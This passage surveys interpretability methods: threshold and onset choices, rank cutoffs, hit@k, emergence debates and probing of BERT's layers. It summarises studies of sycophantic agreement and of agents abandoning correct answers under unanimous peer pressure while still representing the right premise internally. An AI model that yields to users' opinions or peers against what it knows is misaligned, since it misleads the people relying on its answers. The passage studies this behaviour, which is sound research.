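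Crossovers have the same problem when one signal overtakes another gradually. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026), which studies how models encode time horizons, fits an S-shaped curve to the gap between two scores and reports the curve's width as well as its midpoint. In the Qwen3 family, the width grows from 2.8 layers in the 1.7B model to 6.1 in the 14B model. Only the two smallest Qwen models have a midpoint inside the network, about four fifths of the way through. A midpoint beyond the last layer means the gap is still widening at the output. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gap grows almost in a straight line, and the paper concludes that this model has no localizable crossover, although a rule such as "the first layer with half the final gap" would still have returned a layer number.

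### Passing through an answer and settling on it

First exceedance and stabilization depth disagree most when a signal appears and then goes away. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B prompts whose worked examples carry misleading labels. The logit lens showed the correct answer almost 100 percent of the time at layers 9 to 11 of 16, but the rate fell to zero by layer 14. The model therefore has the correct answer by layer 9 under first exceedance, but never settles on it under stabilization depth. A three-layer persistence rule wouldn't remove the disagreement, since the answer stays for three layers. The paper's description, that the model encodes the answer and then overrides it, is more informative than either measure.

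How often predictions leave their final class and later return to it is known for one kind of model. In *When Does Depth Help?*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) tracked predictions through TabPFN-3, a 24-layer transformer that classifies rows of data tables. About 72 percent of predictions reached their final class early and kept it. Another 16 percent reached it, left it for a while and came back, so the first layer that matches the final class comes before their stabilization depth, the layer from which the prediction no longer changes. Gong and colleagues also point out that stabilization depth can be identified only after the last layer has run. The model's internal vectors kept changing substantially past that depth, even for the early, stable predictions.

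The layer at which a prediction counts as settled also depends on how much of the output has to match the final output. In protein models, *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found that the top prediction often agreed with the final one from early layers on, while the KL divergence from the final distribution fell mainly towards the end. These models therefore appear to settle early if only the top prediction has to match, but late if the KL divergence has to be small.

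Stabilization depth has no threshold to adjust, but a single late flip can move it a long way. If the top answer is right from layer 5 onwards except at layer 29, the depth is 30. This makes comparisons between easy and hard questions difficult to interpret. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, used the tuned lens to compare right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in five models. The depths had similar distributions. Of the 85 correlations between a wrong answer and a later depth in their table, 81 are positive, but none exceeds 0.48 and most are below 0.3. (Their text describes the correlations as somewhat weaker than the table does.)

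Kim and colleagues conclude that models settle on an answer at about the same layers whether or not they are uncertain, but treat the weak correlations between uncertainty and depth as a hint that models could adapt their depth. These correlations could also arise if a model processes every question in the same way. When a model is uncertain, its top two answers have similar scores, so small changes flip their order more often and the last flip tends to come later. The choice of lens also matters, since the logit lens and tuned lens gave unrelated prediction depths for individual prompts in GPT-2.

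### Onsets that held when the threshold moved

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, report a layer number that survives nearly everything they try on it. They wanted the layer after which a model retrieves its answer to a multiple-choice question. They ran each question twice, the second time with the letters of two options swapped, and copied the last token's residual vector at one layer from the first run into the second. If Δ is the score of the original letter minus that of the new one, the effect of the copy is

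(Δ_patched − Δ_swapped) / (Δ_original − Δ_swapped)

A value of 0 means the copy changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the original answer. Chen and colleagues define the critical layer as the last one at which the median effect is below 0.1. The critical layer is 16 in Llama-3.1-8B, 17 in Mistral-7B and 27 in Gemma-2-9B. Any threshold from 0.050 to 0.131 gives the same three layers.

It matters little that the range is narrow, because the effect jumps from near zero to above 0.66 within two layers, so even a threshold of 0.6 should move the critical layer by at most one. Two other criteria give similar results. The last layer at which no prompt reaches 50 percent recovery is the same in every model. Chen and colleagues describe this check as needing no effect-size threshold, although 50 percent is one. The logit lens, restricted to the four answer letters, first gives the correct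 answer a probability above 0.4 one layer later, and any cutoff from 0.31 to 0.45 gives the same result.

The paper's main claim about order is that a user's stated opinion enters the last token's vector before the model retrieves an answer. In Llama, the opinion curve, which measures the effect of copying a vector from a run without the opinion into a run with it, starts to rise around layer 12. The threshold check doesn't cover that layer estimate. The order is better supported than the estimate because the label-swap curve stays near zero through layer 16, while the opinion curve is already rising. Any shared threshold that the opinion curve reaches by layer 16 and the label-swap curve does not puts the opinion first.

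Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, tested more settings and got a mixed result. An attention sink is a token, often the first, that receives a large share of attention without mattering to the prediction. Yang and Song count a sink as formed at the first layer where at least half the attention heads give the first token more than 30 percent of their attention on average. They tested 24 settings, combining four values for the 30 percent threshold, three for the required share of heads, and two choices of which positions to average over.

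| Model | Median onset layer across 24 settings |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 in all |
| Qwen3 | 7 in all |
| GLM-4 | 5 to 8 |
| GLM-Z1 | 6 to 11 |

The sinks in GLM-Z1 come and go, and every prompt that Yang and Song examined for this had more than one episode. A stricter setting can probably miss the first episode and catch a later one, which would explain the wide range. Qwen2.5's results depend on the threshold more than its median shows, since the share of prompts with any onset varied from 72 to 100 percent. For Qwen3, 40 of the 50 prompts in the original sample formed a sink at layer 7 and the other 10 at layer 3, so several prompts could change layer without changing the median.

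These cases suggest that an onset is robust to the analyst's choice of rule when the jump is sharp and lasting. A threshold sweep can reveal such a jump.

### Noise and correlated layers

The first layer to exceed a threshold is a biased estimate of onset, even if everyone agrees on the threshold. Noise can cross the threshold at any layer before the true onset, so the chance of an early estimate grows with the number of those layers. A signal that starts weak makes the estimate late because it needs several layers to reach the threshold, and the two errors don't necessarily cancel.

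Persistence rules should filter out isolated crossings, but they work less well if neighbouring layers share their noise. Transformer layers usually do, since each one adds an update to the vector it receives. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues simulated this with 65 layers and a weak signal that began at layer 20. With independent noise, a three-layer rule reported layer 22. When adjacent layers' noise had a correlation of 0.9, the three-layer rule reported layer 1. Under the same conditions, a five-layer rule correctly reported layer 20, but when they resampled the data, its interval ran from layer 0 to layer 22. Every version located strong signals correctly.

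They then measured the problem in Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures, using probes for the parts of a protein that line a binding pocket. They shuffled the labels within each protein 100 times and refitted the probes for each shuffle at each of 48 layers. Shuffling removed the signal, and using the same shuffles at every layer kept the correlation between neighbouring layers. The threshold at each layer was the 96th of the 100 shuffled scores, ranked from lowest to highest, which noise exceeds about 5 percent of the time. The last column below gives the values expected if the layers were independent.

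| Consecutive layers required | Signal-free curves with an onset | Expected if layers were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68–71% | 91% |
| 3 | 12–17% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 4–7% | 0.001% |

Correlation between layers makes a single false crossing somewhat rarer, because 48 similar layers give fewer independent chances for one. But once one layer crosses, the next few probably will too, so false runs of three are more than twenty times as common as they would be if the layers were independent. A significance test at each layer can't detect this. Requiring a run of five layers brought the error rate close to the intended 5 percent here, but the right run length depends on the correlation and the number of layers, so other studies would need to calibrate it on their own shuffled curves.

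A calibrated threshold can still give an uninformative onset. In Boltz-1, pocket information was above the threshold at every layer for all four groups of proteins, so every onset was the first layer. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues had planned for this case and compared the layers at which 90 percent of the gain had accumulated. Known protein families with unfamiliar pockets reached that point last with all three sets of probe features, but the order of the other three groups changed with the features.

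An early onset may also reflect the wording of the prompt. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared probes at their onset layers with a baseline that uses only the prompt's words. The probe did no better than the baseline in 12 of 24 combinations of model and task, including 9 of the 11 that involved recalling facts. For one Qwen model, the onset was layer 5 of 36, where the probe scored 0.654 (0.5 is chance) and the baseline 0.670. Some combinations passed the paper's checks only when it sampled more layers, so the choice of layer spacing can also determine whether a signal has an onset.

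Neuroimaging researchers faced these problems earlier, across time rather than layers. They record brain activity at closely spaced moments, which are correlated, and commonly require several significant moments in a row. They shuffle labels while preserving the order in time, as Rahimimovassagh and colleagues do across layers. Such a test controls the risk of finding an effect where none exists, but it does not ensure that the start of the run is a good estimate of when the effect began. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Guillaume Rousselet, which found that treating the first moment above the threshold as the onset is biased and recommended change-point detection instead. They kept their threshold rule because they had preregistered it.

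A change-point method looks for the place where the curve's behaviour changes, using all the layers at once. In the simplest version, the analyst tries each layer c as the break, fits one average m₁ before it and another, m₂, from c onwards, and chooses the c that minimizes the squared error:

Σ_{ℓ<c} (s_ℓ − m₁)² + Σ_{ℓ≥c} (s_ℓ − m₂)²

This removes the threshold, but the analyst still has to decide whether to look for a jump in level or a change in slope, and how many breaks to allow. Correlated noise can also still look like a break. The errors at the rejected layers indicate how well an onset can be located. For signal B in the invented example, a break at layer 5 has an error of 0.07, and the next best break has an error of 0.25. For signal A, the best break is at layer 4, with an error of 0.045, but layers 3 and 5 do almost as well at 0.049 because A rises steadily and has no sharp onset.

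## Rank cutoffs and hit@k

Researchers often score a layer by the rank of a target token, its position when the vocabulary is sorted by lens score, highest first. They then usually reduce the rank to hit@k, the share of cases where the target is among the k highest-scored tokens. Both steps discard information, and either can change which lens, layer or model scores best.

### What a rank leaves out

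If z_v is the logit of token v, then

rank(v) = 1 + the number of tokens u with z_u > z_v

hit@k = the share of cases with rank(v) ≤ k

Softmax preserves order, so logits and probabilities give the same ranks. Ranks don't show how far apart the scores are, so a token has rank 1 whether it leads by 0.01 logits or by 10.

Scores that keep the gaps between tokens have other faults. The logit difference subtracts a wrong answer's logit from the right answer's, but *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out that this difference can rise just because the wrong answer's logit fell. The log-probability of the right answer barely changes once that answer is the top guess, even if the model's confidence keeps growing. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) uses both logits and probabilities to study multiple-choice answers. Logits reveal when a component pushes an answer down, which is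 hard to see in a probability already near zero. Probabilities show whether a change is specific to the answer tokens or affects the whole vocabulary. The choice of score can also change where an effect appears. In a patching experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the last subject token appeared more important when measured by probability than by logit difference.

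The logarithm of the rank is a compromise. According to *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026), the r-th highest logit approximately follows

z_(r) ≈ μ − α log r

near the top of the vocabulary, where μ and α are constants for a given set of logits. Moving from rank 1,000 to rank 100 then takes the same gain in logits as moving from 100 to 10. Log-rank treats these moves as equal, but percentile rank, the share of the vocabulary that the target beats, treats the first as ten times larger.

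In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) gave Qwen3.6-27B a passage and used the Jacobian lens to track the name of the passage's language. Some prompts asked the model to look up a symbol for that language in a table, and others asked whether the passage contained a question mark. The language's name ranked higher when the task required it. This difference peaked at layer 26 of 64 under percentile rank, but at layer 41 under log-rank. In the model's vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, a rise from rank 100,000 to 6,000 adds 0.38 to the percentile rank and 1.2 to the log-rank (in powers of ten). A rise from 30,000 to 10 adds only 0.12 to the percentile rank but 3.5 to the log-rank.

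Mazaheri also copied activations between prompts to find where information about the language arrives. Measured by log-rank, copying layer 39 had 25 to 38 times the effect of copying any layer below the middle window. Measured by percentile rank, the ratio was 1.1 to 2.7, too small to distinguish from no difference.

The sign of one effect depended on the score used. When the prompt told the model to look up a different, named language, the passage language's percentile rank was 0.039 higher than in the question-mark task, but its log-probability margin over equally frequent tokens was 1.26 lower. Mazaheri calls this a warning rather than a result. The two scores treat the top ranks differently, and only one corrects for frequency, so either difference could explain the reversal.

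### Choosing k

Suppose that two lenses rank the same five targets as follows:

X = 50, 60, 5,000, 8,000, 9,000

Y = 150, 200, 250, 300, 400

| Score | Lens X | Lens Y | Better lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| hit@10 | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| hit@100 | 0.4 | 0 | X |
| hit@500 | 0.4 | 1.0 | Y |
| Median rank | 5,000 | 250 | Y |
| Geometric mean of ranks | 1,015 | 246 | Y |
| Mean of 1/rank | 0.0074 | 0.0043 | X |

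X leads for every k from 50 to 199, and Y leads from 250 to 8,999. A researcher who reads only the top 100 tokens would learn more from X, while one who wants to know whether a lens picks up all five targets would prefer Y. Plotting hit@k against k shows both ranges. As with onset thresholds, changing k can reverse which one leads only if the two curves cross.

### Which tokens compete and which ones count

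A target's rank also depends on which tokens it is compared with. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal rank only the four option letters, so A has rank 1 whenever it scores above B, C and D, even if it is 9,000th in the whole vocabulary.

In Qwen, the eventual answer's average rank among the answer letters improves abruptly at layer 25. On all four question sets, it was between 2.2 and 2.5 just before that layer, where a random letter would average 2.5, and between 1.0 and 1.1 at that layer. How much of the decision is complete by then depends on the labels. With letters, accuracy was 0.70 after the jump and 0.72 at the output. With roman numerals, the steepest improvement was still at layer 25, but accuracy was only 0.57 after the jump and 0.77 at the output. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge that they ignore other forms of an answer, such as "b"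 or "second". The pattern was less distinct when they tracked the top ten tokens of the whole vocabulary during open-ended maths answers.

Recommender systems researchers have studied the same choice, since they often save time by ranking the right item against a small sample of alternatives. Krichene and Rendle proved that sampling can reverse which of two systems scores better, and *Advances and Challenges in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2021) repeats their advice to avoid it. *Candidate Set Sampling for Evaluating Top-N Recommendation* (2023) cites later work that confirmed that sampled and full rankings can disagree, but found that the full set is not always preferable. The parallel is limited because a sample of items stands in for a longer list, whereas the four option letters in a multiple-choice question are the only permitted answers.

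Tracking only the first token of a phrase can leave the phrase ambiguous. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, describe a prompt that implies a black hole without naming it. At layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, the Jacobian lens ranks *black* eighth, but that token could also begin *black coffee*. Given the prompt and the right first token, the models in their study completed the intended phrase 89.9 percent of the time. The first token is therefore a good clue to the phrase, but the completion draws on the prompt as well as the activation the lens reads.

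Their own method scores whole phrases and counts a success if the right phrase reaches the top ten at any layer in a chosen band. Taking the best result over several layers, or over several tokens that could stand for the same thing, gives a target more chances to pass the cutoff. This helps lenses with fluctuating rankings more than steady ones, and three-word names more than one-word names.

### How the cutoff affects *Silent Dissent*

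In *Silent Dissent* (October 2026), Ziang Ni and Peng Zou use a best-of-several-tokens rule and a cutoff, and report enough alternatives to show which conclusions depend on the cutoff. To track the premise an agent abandons when it joins a majority, they use two-step facts, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is. The country, Spain, is the "bridge", which nobody in the conversation names. The agent first answers alone. Scripted peers then unanimously give a wrong answer, such as Rome, and the agent answers again.

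Ni and Zou applied the logit lens and the Jacobian lens to the last token before the second answer. They took the first token of each content word in the bridge's name and kept the best rank. They did the same for a control bridge from an unrelated fact and computed

readout = hit@k(original bridge) − hit@k(control bridge)

averaged over a band of layers. The control is necessary. On development data for the smaller Qwen model, the control itself was in the top 100 between 2 and 5 percent of the time, at least 25 times as often as a random token would be.

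For each of four models, the researchers used development facts to fix the readout, layers and hypotheses, and registered them before collecting test data. They first planned to use k = 10, but no layer of the first model, Qwen3.5-4B, met their criterion at that cutoff. They switched to k = 100 before any test run and kept it for all four models.

They also needed two rules for choosing the layer band. The original rule took every layer, except the last, at which the readout reached 0.5 when the agent answered alone. In Qwen3.6-27B this selected only layer 62 of 64, where the two lenses gave equal readouts, so comparing them would have been pointless. They used that model's development data to write a new rule. It took layers where the Jacobian lens reached 0.3 and led the logit lens by at least 0.25 when the peers agreed with the agent. Llama-3.1-8B failed the original rule and passed the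 new one, while Gemma-4-E4B passed the original and failed the new one.

The table gives the results for agents that gave in. The column without a cutoff shows how far the Jacobian lens ranked the original bridge above the control, in powers of ten.

| Model | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 500 | No cutoff | Jacobian lens's lead, k = 100 | Lead without a cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.79 | Persists |
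| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.22 | Vanishes |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.19 | −0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.03 | Persists |

The column without a cutoff supports the main claim, that agents who gave in still represent their original bridge. The zeros at k = 10 limit that claim, since the bridge was rarely among the words the model was closest to saying. Injecting the bridge's direction adds some support in the Qwen models. It brought back the original answer in 41 percent of cases in the smaller model and 19 percent in the larger, compared with 8 and 9 percent for a control bridge. Ni and Zou call this test exploratory, and it had no effect in Gemma or Llama.

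The Jacobian lens brought the bridge into the top 100 more often than the logit lens did, but it did not generally rank the bridge higher relative to the control. Gemma is the best test, because the rule that selected its layers did not consider the logit lens. Ni and Zou had predicted no difference between the lenses there, but they found that the Jacobian lens led by 0.19 at k = 100. Its lead shrank to 0.07 at k = 500 and became a slight deficit without a cutoff (interval −0.19 to −0.02). In Qwen3.6-27B, the lead also depended on the layer band. At layer 62, which the original rule selected, it was 0.06, with an interval that included zero.

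Comparisons between models depend on the rank cutoff. Llama appears to retain almost nothing at k = 100, but without a cutoff it retains slightly more than Qwen3.6-27B. Within Qwen3.6-27B, the ratio of the readout in agents that gave in to the readout in agents whose peers agreed was 0.45 at k = 100 and 1.09 at k = 500. Ni and Zou present this ratio only as an observation, partly because the two groups answered different questions.

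Llama's low readout also had a cause unrelated to the cutoff. When Ni and Zou hid the agent's earlier answer from it, the readout rose from 0.03 to 0.25 at the same k. Hiding that answer also made Qwen3.5-4B give in on 89 percent of questions instead of 8 percent, a behavioural result that doesn't depend on a lens.

### Frequent tokens and a failed replication

Common tokens such as commas are often the correct next token. A readout that always returned the same list of tokens, sorted by frequency, could therefore achieve a respectable median rank without using the activations.

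A failed replication of the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 ran into this problem. It compared the lens with the logit lens by the median rank each gave to the model's own final prediction on 60 prompts. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in the smallest GPT-2, and in the next larger model it did better at only one of 23 layers, by a negligible margin. When the experimenter kept only the largest 1 percent of the weights in the averaged Jacobian, the lens did better at 7 of the 11 layers. The weights kept were mostly in dimensions where GPT-2's activations are known to be extremely large. The altered lens had improved its score by favouring common tokens. Its top five tokens were all generic filler, and only nine different tokens came first across the 60 prompts.

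Token frequency also made the unaltered lenses' ranks look better. Both lenses add the same fixed bias to the logits, and this bias has a correlation of 0.66 with log token frequency. Removing it worsened the median rank at the first layer from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the Jacobian lens. The logit lens still did better than the Jacobian lens at every layer, so the bias did not cause its advantage here.

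The replication is limited evidence about the Jacobian lens in general. Its larger model has only 355 million parameters, and the replication averaged the Jacobian over at most 150 sequences, whereas Gurnee and colleagues used a thousand prompts. It also tested GPT-2, on which the logit lens works unusually well. The fit was sensitive to its settings too. Skipping the first 32 positions of each text improved the Jacobian lens's early-layer ranks about twentyfold, but not enough to change which lens did better.

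A control token of similar frequency helps separate a real signal from this bias, and Mazaheri's margin score uses such controls. The problem is harder when the study is about frequency itself. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that rare tokens converge on their final prediction later than common ones in all five Pythia models it tested. The gap under the tuned lens was 0.73 to 1.25 times the gap under the logit lens, so the finding holds under both lenses. But both use the same unembedding and would share any bias it introduces.

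### When gradual change looks like a jump

A cutoff can also make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose a target starts at rank 100,000 and improves tenfold every four layers. Its log-rank falls linearly, but its hit@100 jumps from 0 to 1 at layer 12 and its hit@10 does the same at layer 16. *How to use and interpret activation patching* shows a real case in GPT-2 medium, where a rank-based score jumps around layer 15 and reflects none of the other changes in the logits.

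The same issue caused a dispute about the growth of language models. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which are absent in small models and present in large ones, often with an abrupt transition between them. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the choice of score produced many of these transitions. Suppose a model with N parameters gets each token right with a probability that rises smoothly:

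p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α), with c > 0 and α < 0

If an answer has L tokens and all must be right, then, treating the tokens as independent,

accuracy ≈ p(N)^L

expected number of wrong tokens ≈ L(1 − p(N))

For a five-token answer, increasing p from 0.6 to 0.8 to 0.95 raises accuracy from 0.08 to 0.33 to 0.77. The average number of wrong tokens falls steadily from 2 to 1 to 0.25.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with GPT-3 models. Accuracy on four- and five-digit answers rose sharply with model size, but the number of edits needed to correct the same outputs fell smoothly. Larger test sets also showed that the small models' accuracy was above chance rather than zero. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scores, exact string match and multiple-choice accuracy. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy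 and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves more generally that a thresholded score can jump even when the underlying quantity changes in arbitrarily small steps.

Later work disputes how far this explanation goes. Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that exact answers are often what matters, since 37 is wrong as the sum of 15 and 23. Wei also gave examples of tasks whose scaling curves still bend sharply under cross-entropy loss or partial credit. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that performance on two exam benchmarks stayed at chance until pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. The turning point remained when they scored the probability of the correct choice instead of accuracy. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*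 (2026) also reports sharp rises in the probability of the correct token.

Probability can exaggerate a jump even though it is continuous. With two possible answers, a logit difference that rises steadily from −6 to 6 takes the probability from 0.002 to 0.998, and three quarters of that rise happens while the logit difference is between −2 and 2. Evidence from loss is stronger, because loss does not flatten out when the probability is near zero. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many copies of small models from different random seeds and found that the copies fell into two clusters, successes and failures, even when scored by loss. As models grew, the share of successful copies rose gradually, although an individual series of models could jump from one cluster to the other. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of score explains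 some but not all reported cases of emergence.

The corresponding test for layers is to plot a logit difference or log-rank from the same activations, separately for each prompt. A steep average hit@k curve shows only that many prompts cross the cutoff at about the same layer. The letters in *The Hard Decision Layer* cross it this way in Qwen, but their ranks alone cannot show whether the preference appears at full strength at layer 25 or starts small there and grows. A smooth average can also hide sudden changes at different layers in different prompts. A version of Wei's reply applies here too. If the question is which token the model would output if it stopped at layer 20, hit@1 is the right score even if it jumps, because only the top token matters.

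## The disputed order of linguistic tasks in BERT

Probes predict labels rather than tokens, so they need no rank cutoff, but an analyst still has to turn their scores into a claim about depth. The longest-running dispute over such a claim concerns BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT reads a whole sentence at once and learned by predicting masked words. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) reported that its layers follow the same order as older language software, which tagged each word's part of speech, then parsed the grammar, and later identified who did what and which phrases refer to the same thing. Some later studies have confirmed this order and others have contradicted it, partly because they defined "earlier" differently.

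### Eight tasks and two averages

Tenney and colleagues used eight tasks, each of which involves labelling one or two stretches of text. Part-of-speech tagging labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. Constituent labelling gives the type of a phrase, and dependency labelling gives the grammatical link between two words, such as subject or object. Entity labelling classifies a name as a person, place or organization. Semantic role labelling identifies who did something and to whom, while the proto-role task covers finer properties, such as whether the doer acted on purpose. Relation classification identifies the relation between two things, such as cause and effect, and coreference labelling marks whether two phrases refer to the same thing.

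For each task, they trained a series of probes on frozen vectors. Probe P_ℓ receives a weighted mixture of all layers from 0 (the word embeddings, which carry no context) up to ℓ:

mixture = Σ_k s_k h_k, where s = softmax(a)

Training sets the numbers in a along with the rest of the probe. The centre of gravity uses the weights of the probe that receives every layer:

centre of gravity = Σ_ℓ ℓ s_ℓ

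The expected layer uses scores instead. If S_ℓ is the score of P_ℓ, the gain from adding layer ℓ is Δ_ℓ = S_ℓ − S_(ℓ−1), and

expected layer = Σ_ℓ ℓ Δ_ℓ / Σ_ℓ Δ_ℓ

The centre of gravity is the average layer a probe draws on when it can use all of them. The expected layer is the average layer at which the probe's score improves as deeper layers are added. Because both are averages, neither shows where improvement begins. A task that gains half its points at layer 1 and half at layer 11 has an expected layer of 6, even though its score doesn't improve at that layer.

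Tenney and colleagues found tagging in the lowest layers, followed by parsing, entities, semantic roles and coreference. But the average layer for a task depends on whether it is computed from gains in the probe's score or from its mixing weights. In the 24-layer version of BERT, most of the gains come in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights concentrate in layers 9 to 20. A probe can get many examples right from shallow cues, which raises scores in early layers even if the same probe would put more weight on a later layer when given access to it.

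The averages also rank some tasks differently. The mixing weights for relations and proto-roles were nearly uniform, and uniform weights over layers 0 to 24 have a centre of gravity of 12. Both tasks therefore rank below constituents and dependencies by centre of gravity, although their expected layers are among the highest. A centre near the middle can mean that a task depends on the middle layers or on no layers in particular. Tenney and colleagues also reported how far each task's weights were from uniform, which distinguishes the two cases.

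"BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline" claims this order only on average. In one of its examples, "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", *smoked* means *beat* and Toronto is a team. By layer 2 or 3, the probes identified Toronto as the thing acted on, but its entity label changed from a place to an organization over layers 3 to 7. The semantic role came before the entity type, the reverse of the average order.

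### New weights, languages and examples

A mixing weight depends on the length of the vectors it multiplies as well as on their usefulness. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021) raises this objection to the centre of gravity. Suppose that layers 0 and 12 contribute equally to a mixture. If their vectors are equally long, the centre of gravity is 6. If the vectors at layer 0 are a tenth as long, layer 0 needs ten times the weight of layer 12, and the centre drops to 1.1.

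This matters a great deal for XLNet, whose embedding vectors are far shorter than those of its other layers. An earlier study had found large weights on the embedding layer and inferred that XLNet relies on it for coreference. BERT's vectors have similar lengths throughout, so the objection is weaker for the original result, although even small differences might affect it, according to the paper. The expected layer avoids this problem because it depends on how well the probes perform rather than directly on the weights.

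*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim, 2020) tested whether the order holds outside English by applying the same kind of probe to BERTje, a Dutch BERT, and mBERT, a BERT trained on 104 languages. The tests covered tagging, dependencies, entities and coreference on six Dutch datasets. Both models showed roughly the same order as in English, though mBERT's weights peaked in earlier layers than BERTje's. The curves for tagging and dependencies were mostly the same on Wikipedia articles as on news.

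One summary of Tenney and colleagues' result gives the English order as tagging, entities, dependencies, and coreference. Their own poster lists parsing before entities, though both accounts put tagging first and coreference last.

De Vries and colleagues also found that adding a late layer sometimes lowered a probe's score, which they attribute to overfitting. Such losses can badly distort the expected layer. If a probe gains 10 points at layer 2 and loses 1 at layer 12, its expected layer is (20 − 12) / 9, or about 0.9, which is earlier than any layer where the score improved.

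De Vries and colleagues' results for part-of-speech tagging make it doubtful that a task belongs to a single layer. They trained a separate probe on each of the 13 layers of each model, and 85 percent of the test words were tagged correctly by all 26 probes. On the remaining 1,720 words, scores for closed classes such as determiners and conjunctions rose for about six layers and then levelled off. Verb scores kept rising for longer than noun scores, while adjective and adverb scores fell in later layers. BERTje's probes tagged one instance of *maar* ("but") correctly in most layers but mislabelled it as an adverb in layers 4, 5 and 10. De Vries and colleagues conclude that the pipeline is real but less orderly than a list of each task's best layer suggests, and they recommend combining layers instead of picking the best one.

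The choice of test examples can reverse the order of tasks. In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) kept the expected layer as their statistic and used seven of the original tasks, leaving out tagging. They sorted the test examples by context length, the distance between the outermost words a label depends on. This is the length of the name when labeling a name, and the distance between the linked words when labeling a dependency. Longer contexts raised the expected layer for coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations.

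At every range of lengths, dependencies had a lower expected layer than entities. But if all the dependencies span at least nine words and all the entities span three to five, dependencies come out higher. This is possible because the expected layer of a mixed test set is an average over its groups. If the score is accuracy,

expected layer = Σ_c g_c E_c / Σ_c g_c

where E_c is the expected layer for examples of length c, and g_c is what those examples add to the total gain. As an invented case, let dependencies have expected layers of 2 for short examples and 6 for long ones, and let entities have 3 and 7. Dependencies come first in both groups. If 90 percent of the gain for dependencies comes from long examples and 90 percent of the gain for entities comes from short ones, the averages are 5.6 for dependencies and 3.4 for entities.

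To compare two tasks fairly, Slobodkin and colleagues gave both the same mix of lengths:

difference = Σ_c [E(task 2, c) − E(task 1, c)] · P(c | task 1)

Here P(c | task 1) is the share of task 1's examples that have length c. Compared with the raw difference in expected layers, this correction made one gap more than 50 times larger (a change of 1.24 layers) and shrank another by 86 percent (0.73 layers). It also reversed the order of some pairs of tasks. Allowing each task to have any mix of lengths produced 196 different rankings of the seven tasks.

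With the same question, activations, probes and statistic, the result could be described as "BERT handles entities before dependencies" or as the opposite, depending on the mix of examples. Using the natural mix is reasonable for claims about a task as it occurs in ordinary text, because long links are part of what dependencies are. But the resulting order doesn't show that a task comes late because it is semantic rather than syntactic, since the distance between the words could explain the same result. Slobodkin and colleagues reproduced the original numbers and object only to this interpretation.

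In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) questioned whether layers are the right unit of analysis. Their probe, GridLoc, takes account of token positions, training rounds and random seeds as well as layers. They found no conclusive support for a pipeline, and argued that BERT has linguistic structure that depth alone doesn't capture.

The added factors affect the original claim differently. Random seeds only add noise, but the number of training rounds is an analyst's choice. Mixing weights usually start equal, so a probe that stops training early will have a centre of gravity nearer the middle of the network. Position changes the question somewhat, because a layer may hold information about a word at another word's position, where a probe restricted to the original word would miss it. A lack of conclusive support is a weaker result than a reversal, since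 it leaves open whether the original order is right.

### Removing a property

These studies all measure how well a probe can read a property from BERT. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) instead measured how BERT's word predictions change when the property is removed. The method trains a linear probe for the property, deletes from the vectors the directions the probe relies on, and repeats until a new linear probe does barely better than always guessing the most common label. BERT then continues its computation with the altered vectors. As a control, the researchers deleted the same number of random directions.

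At the last layer, deleting part-of-speech information lowered word prediction accuracy from 94 to 62 percent, compared with 90 percent for the control. Deleting information about where phrases start and end did not lower accuracy, although probes could find these boundaries with 83 to 85 percent accuracy. A probe can therefore succeed at a layer where removing the property does not affect the prediction. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) found that the results of probing for syntax do not explain how well models do on targeted tests of syntax.

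Elazar and colleagues then deleted properties at each layer of the 12-layer BERT in turn. With ordinary input, deletion reduced accuracy most at layer 11 for both part-of-speech information (41 points) and entity information (31 points). This late position fits the pipeline for entities but not for part-of-speech tagging.

The result changed when they masked the word that BERT had to predict. Part-of-speech information now mattered most around layer 3, with another peak at layer 12. Entity information mattered most at layer 4 and phrase boundaries at layers 5 to 7. This order starts with part-of-speech tagging, as in the pipeline, but puts entities before phrase boundaries.

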